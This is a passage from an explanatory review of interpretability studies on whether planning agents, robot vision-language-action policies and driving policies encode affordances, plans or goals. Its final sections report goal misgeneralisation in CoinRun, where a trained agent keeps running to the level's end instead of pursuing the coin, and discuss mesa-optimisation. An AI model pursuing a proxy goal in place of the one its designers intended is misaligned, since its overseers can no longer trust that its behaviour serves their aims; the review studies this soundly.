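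That channel might still code value or policy, since the lethal combinations also reduce the chance of reaching the coin and call for a jump. An experimenter could check by placing the items on a ledge that the agent has no reason to visit, where neither its value nor its next move depends on which ones are lethal. If the channel codes affordances, it should distinguish them there too. This check would be most useful in the later layers, because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere and a third-layer channel can't detect whether a distant ledge is on the agent's route.

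## Do planning agents encode what they can do or what they will do?

In CoinRun, any affordance that depends on the wider scene has to be computed in the later layers, which nobody could decipher. Researchers have had more success interpreting agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle that requires planning many moves ahead. These agents have features that link each square of the board to an action, much as an affordance does. The features encode affordances if the action is one the agent can take on that square, but not if it is one the agent will take.

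### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small board with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent, such as pushing a box into a corner. The usual research version has four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area. The agent gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, gains 10 for completing the level and loses a small amount for every step.

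*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and co-workers introduced in 2019. The agent is model-free, so its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Each of its three layers is a grid the size of the board with 32 channels, so every square has 32 activations in each layer. The layers keep their state between moves and run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

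After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. It solved more of the difficult levels when the experimenters held it still for a few steps at the start, which suggested it used the time to plan.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan in terms of individual squares, and they defined two concepts for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has a "never" class for squares where the event will not happen before the episode ends. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the experimenters had to let it finish each episode before labelling the earlier frames.

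The smallest probes, called 1x1 probes, predict a square's label from the 32 activations at that square. With five classes, this takes only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Baseline probes predict the same labels from the raw observation. Both kinds also have a larger version that covers a three-by-three patch of squares.

Most squares belong to the "never" class, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it names that class. The table shows the average F1 score over the five classes for probes on the agent's second layer. A probe that always answered "never" would score less than 0.2.

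| What the probe reads | Agent's approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw observation of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw observation of a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The network evidently computed this information, since similar probes could not decode it from the observation. It also stored the information at the corresponding square, since adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the network probes. The network outputs only the next move and a value estimate, so the probes were not just decoding its output.

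The agent's plan is organised by place rather than by time, which is why it closely resembles a map of affordances. To test whether the agent instead stored its plan as an ordered list of moves, Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 weights to predict each of its next ten actions. These did only slightly better than the baseline.

### How plans form and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several routes often grew at once. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted the agent's eventual actions more accurately.

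Some routes appeared and were later replaced. In one level, the early arrows showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. That route could not work, because the box would have blocked the agent from getting behind it to push it further. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that did work. In other levels, the arrows first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going elsewhere.

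These discarded routes are evidence that the agent considers pushes it never makes. But they aren't a record of what it can do, because some of the early arrows marked impossible pushes.

The agent formed plans even when the experimenters removed it from the board. A board without the agent affords no pushes, yet arrows still connected the boxes to the targets. The arrows therefore seem to depend more on the layout of boxes, targets and walls than on what the agent can do at that moment. In some of these levels, however, the plan later disappeared, which Bush and colleagues could not explain.

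### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the decoded plan controls behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" vector to the activations at every square of the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

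| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 3, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on their own DRC agent, trying to change single moves at arbitrary points in difficult standard levels. Editing the activations along their probe for box directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.1% for their probe for the agent's own directions. When they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without leaving a box stuck, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. The agent's own path therefore seems to follow from its plan for the boxes.

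The agent tended to resist edits that would have made it push a box somewhere it could not get it out of. So its activations must contain some information about the consequences of a push, beyond the arrow at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the other squares still held the old plan, which conflicted with the edit.

### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that single channels in the same network represent the plan. Of its 96 channels, 20 represent pushing a box in a particular direction, 10 represent the agent moving in a particular direction, and 29 represent some combination of directions. They call these 59 the path channels. A high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps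 and others cover up to about fifty, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen at the same square at different times.

Eight of the other 37 channels seem to encode objects. They mainly mark the targets, and some also mark boxes or the agent. Eight more pick out the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning. When the experimenters stopped the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

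Because each channel has a readable meaning, the weights between channels are readable too. They build a plan as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy this activation one square further along, either forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass it to a channel for another direction, which makes the route turn.
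3. Walls produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over.
4. If channels for different directions are active at the same square, they inhibit one another until only the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a board with two equally short routes to the target, down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When they deleted the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active. In 2024 the group had found no evidence that the agent held two plans at once, but this result shows that the network briefly represents a push that is possible but that the agent will not make.

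The extension kernels are also the closest thing in this network to general knowledge of affordances. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, which is true on every board, whatever the agent decides to do. But this knowledge is in the weights, while the activations, where one would look for features, mostly contain the plan that the weights produce.

### Possible pushes and intended pushes

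Both of Bush and colleagues' concepts describe what the agent will do, so in the terms used here they are a form of policy coding that extends beyond the next move. The "never" class makes the difference from affordance coding clear:

| Square | Could the agent push a box off it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A wall | no | never |
| A corner with a box stuck in it | no | never |
| A target with a box on it and open floor all round | yes | never |
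| Open floor beside the planned route | yes, after bringing a box there | never |
| A box that the agent could push up or right, and will push right | yes, in both directions | right |

An affordance code would distinguish the first two rows from the next two and record both options in the last row. A probe that predicts the label perfectly does neither. The network may still encode this information, since one layer can hold both a plan and a list of options, but the probe's success isn't evidence of such a list.

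The interventions have the same limitation. Adding the "never" vector to a good path made the agent avoid it as if it were blocked. But the vector came from a probe trained on labels that group blocked squares together with unwanted ones, so its effect cannot show whether the network distinguishes them.

The negative activations at walls are more promising. In 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for cases where part of a plan faded after a neighbouring square turned negative, then forced that square to be positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The negative values therefore help to remove routes, and at walls they mark impossible moves. However, a short-term channel can also turn negative because another direction was selected or because the push would leave a box stuck, so a negative value alone does not show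 whether the agent can't make a move or just won't.

A probe for possible but unused pushes would address this question. Its labels would come from the rules of the game instead of the agent's behaviour. A push is possible if the square in front of the box is free and the agent can reach the square behind it. The experimenter would exclude every push that the agent goes on to make, then train the probe to distinguish possible pushes from impossible ones among the rest. If the probe succeeded, the network would have to contain information about the agent's options that is not just a copy of its plan.

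The raw observation would again be an important baseline, because the squares next to a box already reveal much of the answer. The best test cases would be pairs of boards that look identical around the box but differ in whether the agent can get behind it. Comparing harmless pushes with ruinous ones, such as pushing a box into a corner, would also help. Both kinds of push are possible, so they should look similar in an affordance code but different in a value code.

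The network's planning method requires it to rule out impossible pushes along the routes it evaluates, so a probe for possible pushes might well succeed there. Planning depends much less on whether a box could be pushed in a direction that no sensible route would use. The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues mentions a probe for "possible box directions" with an accuracy of about 30%, but it doesn't define the label or give a baseline, and the sentence about the probe is incomplete.

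### A different game

The Sokoban results hold for several networks, though changing the game made more difference than changing the network. Bush and colleagues also decoded both concepts from DRC agents of other sizes and from a convolutional network without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more agents trained from different random starting points.

In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The game has no boxes, so only the concept for the agent's own movement carries over. Bush and colleagues found little evidence of this concept in a DRC agent trained on the game. Probes did better when the label covered only the next 16 steps, but it was still unclear whether each position stored the direction of movement or only whether the agent would visit the square.

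The decoded paths often led to a pill or, while the ghosts were edible, to a ghost. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans as far as a destination like these rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. If so, their labels only roughly match what the agent represents. The ghosts are also an example of an object whose affordance changes. But eating a ghost earns 5 points, so the change in the agent's paths could equally reflect value. It could also reflect colour, since the ghosts change colour when they become edible.

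### What the plan shows about the goal

A decoded Sokoban plan contains more information about the agent's goal than a list of possible pushes, which would be the same whatever the agent wanted. The arrows end at target squares, and they do so on boards with five or six boxes as well as the usual four. An observer can often tell which box is meant for which target before the agent has touched either. (Researchers have looked for plans inside language models too, where it is harder to establish that a decoded goal controls behaviour.)

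But the arrows do not show why the agent takes boxes to targets. Its goal might be to cover targets, to complete levels, or to put boxes on squares of a certain colour. These always went together in training, and the routes would look the same in each case. Similarly, if a path in Mini PacMan ends at a pill, the agent could be going there for the 2 points that the pill earns or for the ghosts it can eat afterwards.

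Decoded plans can also correct a mistaken reading of behaviour. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It seems to do this to gain time for planning, but someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the wandering itself was useful. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was worse than usual when these circles began, and that it grew by 2.03 squares per step during them, compared with 1.37 at other times. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

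The agent usually takes the shortest route, as one would expect from the penalty on each step. But the path channels suggest that it takes whichever route connects the box to the target first. Activation spreads only a few squares per tick, so a short route normally connects first and suppresses its rivals. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The agent took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the agent took the shorter one. In ordinary play, preferring short routes and preferring whichever route connects first lead to nearly the same behaviour, and finding a case where they differ required knowledge of the mechanism.

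Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that uses an explicitly represented objective to guide an internal search. The competing routes are good evidence of a search, but the objective is harder to locate. The network has channels that mark the targets and weights that start routes at them, but the group had earlier looked for a separate value for each plan and failed to find one. One could call the target channels an explicit objective, or say that the preference for targets exists only in how the weights use those channels.

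## Do robot policies form affordance features?

What a robot arm can do with an object depends on the arm as well as the object. *Visual Affordances* (Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) gives the example of a cup 5 centimetres across. A gripper that opens to 5.5 centimetres can hold the cup by its side, while one that opens to 2.5 centimetres can only grasp the rim. A policy that worked with both grippers would have to take the size of both the cup and the gripper into account, so robots are a natural place to look for affordance features.

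Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start from a model trained on internet images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations in which people steer the robot. The VLAs below learned this way, without a reward, so the theories about which distinctions reward preserves apply to them only indirectly. Imitation teaches a policy the distinctions the demonstrators' movements depended on, but little about actions that no demonstrator took.

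In much of the research on robot affordances, engineers supply the affordances as labels, maps or extra modules. Even if these help, an ordinary policy may not form affordance features by itself.

### Affordance maps

An affordance map gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which is high where the robot can usefully act. A network learns to produce these maps by training on images in which people or a simulator have marked the relevant regions. The robot then computes a gripper pose within the region the network highlights.

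Apicella and colleagues define a visual affordance relative to a task, so that only one action, one region and one pose remain, because they consider the problem too generic for robotics otherwise. For the task "close the bottle", an affordance map would mark the cap, although the robot could also lift the bottle by its body. This definition departs from Gibson's principle that affordances don't change with the observer's needs. It also brings the map closer to policy coding, because the map marks where the robot should act rather than everywhere it could act.

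An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, produced maps of this kind from demonstrations in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. They replayed each demonstration in a physics simulator that lists every contact between objects. For each frame, they looked ahead to the next object that the gripper would touch and found the pixel u* where the contact would appear. The map's value at pixel u is

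A(u) = exp(−‖u − u*‖² / 2σ²),

which is a bright spot of fixed width σ centred on the contact point. While the arm approaches a mug, the spot stays on the mug. Once the gripper has the mug, the spot jumps to the plate where the mug will go. Like the labels for the Sokoban probes, these maps record what the robot goes on to do.

### Adding maps to a policy

An and colleagues attached an affordance head, a small network that predicts the map, to a VLA with a two-billion-parameter backbone. The backbone is the part that processes images and text, and the head reads several of its layers. A learned matrix W, called the bridge, then adds one of the head's intermediate features *r* to the visual features *v* that the action module receives:

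v′ = v + Wr.

| Version | LIBERO success |
|---|---|
| No head | 93.1% |
| Training the head also changes the backbone | 85.5% |
| Training the head leaves the backbone alone; W starts at zero | 93.6% |
| Training the head leaves the backbone alone; W starts at random values | 96.2% |

In a separate test, the policy received the true map as an extra input image. Success fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, with the largest drop, 19 points, on long tasks. An and colleagues think the map gave the policy a shortcut that competed with the instruction. This is plausible, but both this test and the run that scored 85.5% used a preliminary version of the set-up. Each version in the table was also run with only one random seed.

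The harm from the extra image and the benefit from the head don't show what the policy represents. A redundant input can confuse a policy with or without affordance features, and the head can help even if the finished policy doesn't use it. In a version whose bridge started at zero, the bridge stayed so weak that switching it off after training made no difference. When the bridge started with random values, switching it off cut success on one group of tasks by 28 points in preliminary runs. That policy relied on the head's feature, but through a connection the experimenters had built.

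The head's accuracy is more relevant, because training the head never changed the backbone. On new frames, the head predicted contact points within a few pixels of the true ones, and it picked the right object even when two were identical. The backbone's features therefore contained enough information to locate the next contact. However, the head has several layers of its own and also receives the instruction, and An and colleagues did not report training the same head on raw images for comparison. Besides, any policy that reaches for the right object has to work out where to touch it, so the head could succeed even if the backbone had no record of the other objects the robot could grasp.

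### Unfamiliar tools

In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether affordance information helps a robot use tools it has never held. The robot had to move a keyring between pegs, cut sand or lift a plate out of a rack. For each tool, the policy received 12 numbers describing the tool's working part. For a hook, they give its position, the line of its tip and the side it opens on. An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the numbers by reconstructing the tool in a simulator and testing which parts could do the job.

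The policy was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The table shows its average success over the three tasks on a real robot.

| Policy | Tools from the demonstrations | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| With the agent's descriptions | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| With descriptions from people | 54.0% | 47.3% |

On new tools, π0.5 alone kept only about a fifth of its success, while the version with descriptions from people kept almost nine tenths. These descriptions are closer to affordance coding than the maps are, because tools of different shapes get the same numbers if their working parts have the same position and direction. π0.5 was trained on ten demonstrations with each of 5 to 12 tools per task, but it evidently did not learn an equivalent feature that it could apply to new tools.

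Extra input probably helped here but not in the map experiment because here it gave the policy information that it could not work out. In LIBERO, the policy could already find most contact points. The training also differed. Zhou and colleagues added examples in which they changed the position or direction of the tool's working part and replanned the movement to match, so the policy had practice following the descriptions. Neither team examined how the policy encoded the supplied information internally.

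### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied policies that were not given affordances. They began with a typical failure, in which a policy puts a can of soup into a basket on command but drops it on the floor if the basket is five centimetres further to the left. They asked whether such policies represent the object and the task, or just a path through particular points in space.

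π0.5 consists of a vision-language model, which reads the images and the instruction, and an action expert, which produces the next 50 movements. The expert has 18 layers. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run task A successfully and record the activations of the expert's last two layers throughout.
2. Put the policy in a different scene, B, and tell it to do task B.
3. At every step, overwrite the activations of those two layers with the ones from task A.

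If the recorded activations represented the task in general terms, the policy might apply them to the objects in scene B. If they represented a path, the arm would repeat its movements from task A. To measure this, Grant and colleagues calculated

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B),

where *a* is the motor command after the injection, and a_A and a_B are the commands from normal runs of the two tasks. The cosine is 1 if two commands point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. They counted Δ above 0.05 as an override by task A, and left out near-ties, where Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05.

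π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The table compares it with four other VLAs. The third column counts near-ties too, and for X-VLA and GR00T it is based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commands.

| Model | Override, near-ties left out | Override, near-ties included | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
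| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The lower rates for SmolVLA and GR00T don't necessarily mean these models represent tasks more abstractly. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for injections into its vision-language model. The experimenters could also overwrite only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, because of how it runs its layers. GR00T's rate ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across groups of tasks, and was much lower with the velocity measure.

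Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. When they told the model to put a plush toy in a bowl but injected activations from a block-stacking task, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they told it to stack the blocks but injected activations from the toy task, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without an injection, or with random activations of the same size, it did the wrong task once in 97 trials.

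They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm closed and then released its gripper at the recorded position, which was either empty or held the wrong block.

### What the replay shows

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations encode a "coordinate-bound motor program". This is a form of policy coding in which the plan consists of positions in the workspace. It specifies where to go regardless of what is there or what the robot could do with it, so it is neither object coding nor affordance coding.

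However, the experiment could hardly have found anything else in these layers. They are the last two in the expert, so after the overwriting, no later layer can adjust the movement to scene B. π0.5's expert turns random noise ε into movements, and Grant and colleagues show that under injection

final movement = recorded movement + (ε_B − ε_A),

where ε_A and ε_B are the noise in the two runs. When they used the same noise in both, they got the recorded movement back exactly. The injection therefore plays back old motor commands, and it would do so even if every earlier layer encoded objects or affordances.

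On the real arm, the same policy reached for the object in its new position when nothing was injected, so it must have used the object's current position somewhere in its computation. This is evidence against a stronger reading of the result. The random activations show that the override was not just a reaction to disturbance, but they don't rule out playback. Injecting activations into earlier layers of the expert would be more informative, if the later layers could still respond to scene B.

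How these policies behave without any injection is better evidence that they depend on coordinates. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects in LIBERO tasks, on which π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found a task that π0.5 failed in all 25 runs from one block of random starting layouts but completed in 23 and 20 of 25 runs from the neighbouring blocks. These failures show that the policy copes badly with some positions, but not which features are responsible.

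### Features for grasping, lifting and speed

With sparse autoencoders, researchers can look for individual features instead of replacing whole layers. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them and searched for features related to concepts such as "open", "put" and "bowl". In π0.5, a single feature perfectly separated the two tasks that involve opening something from the other eight. With only two such tasks, though, the feature might just have responded to those two scenes. Grant and colleagues also point out that steering a single feature can't show whether it represents an object or the object's usual location, because the two vary together in training.

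In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change at important moments in a task. They found these moments from the arm's path alone, by picking the fewest points that closely reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. They then grouped similar moments within each task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. Many groups corresponded to events such as a grasp or a release. A feature scored highly if its activation spiked, or stepped up or down, at such an event.

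Jin and colleagues tested the features by setting the highest-scoring ones to zero, one at a time. In the last layer of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, this lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Zeroing the features with the highest average activation lowered it only to about 64%, and zeroing random ones had almost no effect. In π0.5's vision-language model, zeroing single features made little difference. In its action expert, zeroing any of the top features nearly always made the robot fail, however they were ranked.

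A feature whose activation jumps when the robot grasps an object could encode that the gripper has closed, that it should close now, or that the object is within reach and narrow enough to hold. Only the last is an affordance. An affordance feature should also respond to objects the robot could grasp but doesn't, and a method that starts from the arm's movements has no examples of such cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear what individual features mean.

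Some features seem to affect how the robot moves. With one feature in π0.5's expert amplified by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average and still completed the task in all 30 trials. This feature came from the random sample, not from the event ranking.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found similar control over speed and height without sparse autoencoders. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, and they identified the words that each vector most favoured. They picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" or "up" and held their activations at a constant value. In OpenVLA, the "fast" groups made the gripper move 27.73% further on average than the "slow" groups. The word "fast" evidently kept some of its meaning when the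 model learned to control a robot, but speed describes the robot's movement, not what a scene allows it to do.

Using the same kind of translation, Grant and colleagues found that 25.8% of neurons in the first layer of π0.5's vision-language model favoured verbs of motion, such as "pick" or "push", and 22.3% favoured names of objects. In the last layer, the shares were 40.3% and 17.7%. A neuron associated with "push" could encode either that the robot can push something or that it is about to, so these shares alone don't show that the model progresses from coding objects to coding affordances.

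Aiden Swann and co-workers drew a different distinction in 2026, between general and memorised features. According to Jin and colleagues, Swann's team trained a classifier to distinguish the two using statistics about the features' activations, and named individual features by comparing their activations with video of the robot. A feature that generalises across tasks is a better candidate for encoding an affordance than one tied to a few demonstrations, but it might encode a general movement, such as lowering the gripper.

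### Other cars on the road

A driver also has to perceive affordances, such as whether there is room to change lanes. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied driving policies in a simulator based on recorded traffic. One policy learned by imitating human drivers and another through PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent. The researchers trained probes to predict which cell of an eight-by-eight grid around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

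Probes on the policies' activations outperformed probes on the raw input, mainly for simple manoeuvres such as driving straight. With more training data, this advantage concentrated more on vehicles that would soon be close to the car. But the policies still did not distinguish approaching vehicles from those moving away. In runs that ended in a collision, the probe's signal concentrated near the car only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

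Whether a car can pull in ahead of another vehicle is an affordance. It depends on the car's own speed and acceleration as well as the other vehicle's future position, so that position alone is not an affordance. An intervention by Jeon and colleagues came closer to testing for affordance features. They edited the features of one vehicle, either to put its predicted position in the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction. The car's own decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the PPO policy. The policies' predictions about other vehicles therefore affect their plans for the car. But the plan is policy coding, and it could change without any separate feature for "no room here".

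When all the other vehicles were removed, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road allows every manoeuvre that a busy one does. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policies had come to depend on other vehicles because the training data rarely showed a car alone. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more data.

### How broad was the training?

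The VLAs all started from models with broad training, but the experimenters mostly studied them after fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks.

| Study | Data for the final stage of training |
|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues, simulation | mainly LIBERO, with 40 tasks |
| Grant and colleagues, real arm | 335 demonstrations of seven tasks |
| An and colleagues | LIBERO |
| Jin and colleagues, simulation | LIBERO |
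| Häon and colleagues | ten LIBERO tasks in simulation; 75 and 120 demonstrations on a real arm |
| Zhou and colleagues | ten demonstrations with each of 5 to 12 tools per task |
| Jeon and colleagues | up to about 80,000 recorded traffic scenes |

Narrow training could well explain why policies fail when objects move. If the basket is always in about the same place, a policy can imitate the demonstrations by going to that place, just as a CoinRun agent can succeed by running to the end of the level if the coin is always there. Fine-tuning may also leave the model's earlier knowledge largely intact and mainly change its movements. When Häon and colleagues compared a VLA before and after fine-tuning on a robot dataset, the most significant changes almost all involved the tokens that stand for motor commands.

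Nobody has tested this explanation properly. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168 demonstrations instead of 1,693, and the override rate stayed at 100%. But they changed the number of demonstrations, not the variety of object positions. Playback from the last two layers would also probably have worked in either case. A better experiment would keep the number of demonstrations constant, vary how widely the objects are spread across the table, and move the objects without injecting anything.

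Varied positions would give a policy a reason to separate objects from coordinates, but not affordances from objects. For that, the training would also have to vary what the robot can do with the same object, for instance by switching between the two grippers that Apicella and colleagues describe. A policy that had trained with both, and could see which one it had, would allow the following test of a feature that responds to the 5-centimetre cup:

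| Change to the scene | Coordinates | Object coding | Affordance coding (can hold by the side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is 10 cm further left | differs | same | same |
| A jar of the same width replaces the cup | same | differs | same |
| The narrow gripper replaces the wide one | same | same | differs |

The lost ability should not affect the task, as with the gems in the row-of-cells game, so the robot's instruction should involve another object.

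## Does a feature that tracks a reward show what the agent pursues?

Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their CoinRun agent that responded to coins and raised the value estimate, but experiments that moved the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing coins. A similar study of an agent that looks for cheese in mazes reached firmer conclusions about that agent's goals.

### Moving the coin

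In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident.

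This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remained competent but no longer did what the reward should have taught it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the problem formally. Let π be the agent's policy, R the intended reward and R′ a different reward, and let π(R) be the policy that earns the most of R. The agent misgeneralises if

in training: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R), and

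in new situations: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) differs from π(R).

In CoinRun, R gives 1 for touching the coin, and R′ gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. An agent killed by the first saw would also earn little R, but that would be a failure of ability.

In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tried a way to tell these failures apart. They generated paths through a simple grid and calculated how probable each path was for a goal-seeker, averaging over all the squares that could be its goal, and for a simple device that reacts only to the cell in front of it. Comparing the two gave the probability that a path came from a goal-seeker. This was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere. A path to the goal's new position also scored 0.9999, so a high score doesn't mean that the goal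 is the intended one. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Counting coins is a poor way to find out whether an agent pursues them. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a policy that just moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it missed the coin and then jumped up and down against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

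Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% cut the share of test levels in which the agent ran past the coin to the end to roughly a third, although agents died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Touching the coin completes the level wherever it lies, so the coin's affordance was the same in all these experiments. The agents treated it differently because its position in training differed.

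### A second look at the coin feature

The network that Hilton and colleagues had interpreted might have been an exception, so the experimenters also ran it on levels where the coin had been moved. Like their own agent, it ran to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident.

They then repeated the feature analysis on the new levels, where the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value estimate. A single direction in the third layer had picked out coins on ordinary levels, but now several directions had coins among their strongest examples, sometimes together with saws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The experimenters considered this somewhat inconclusive. A plot of the value estimate over a whole episode gave clearer evidence. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was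 about to reach the far wall.

Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different version without the grey squares that show the agent's velocity. These levels therefore differed from the training levels even more than the experimenters had realised. The missing squares may also have affected the coin channel in particular, because it had responded to one of them.

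Hilton also pointed out that the experimenters had used the new levels both to choose the directions and to calculate the attributions. The old coin direction might still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly for the method to select it. Choosing the directions on ordinary levels and calculating their attributions on the new ones could test this. If the coin direction did contribute less, either the early layers activated it less or the later layers gave it less weight, and Hilton expected a mixture of both. The example images can also mislead, because they show only the patches that activate a direction most. A direction that puts a small weight on coins may have coins in most of its examples.

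Koch and colleagues later avoided these problems by examining the critic's output, its value estimates, instead of its features. They compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. However, they used their own agent, which had a deeper network than the one Hilton and colleagues had studied, so the result does not settle how much the coin mattered to the critic in which the coin feature was found.

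### Why the first reading misled

The coin and the end wall always appear together in ordinary levels, so training does not determine how much the critic's value estimate depends on each. Attribution would correctly measure the coin's share, whatever it was. But if the coin were in the middle of a level, a critic that relied only on the coin would give a different estimate from one that relied only on the wall.

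The coin feature may have responded partly to a nearby wall and not just to the coin, since the network once misidentified a background shape next to a wall as a coin. That would help explain why the coin's contribution disappeared when the coin moved.

Even if the critic had assigned high value to the coin itself, that would not have shown that the agent pursued it, because the critic does not choose the actions. Deleting the critic's output after training would not change any of the agent's actions.

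Koch and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through, and showed that the actor's behavior can diverge from the critic's value estimates. The table lists the predictions for three possible goals.

| Test | Touch the coin | Be at the end wall | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | runs to the end | runs to the end | runs to the end |
| Coin in the middle | goes to the coin | runs to the end | runs to the end |
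| End wall that the agent can pass through | goes to the coin | stays at the wall or returns to it | walks through the wall |

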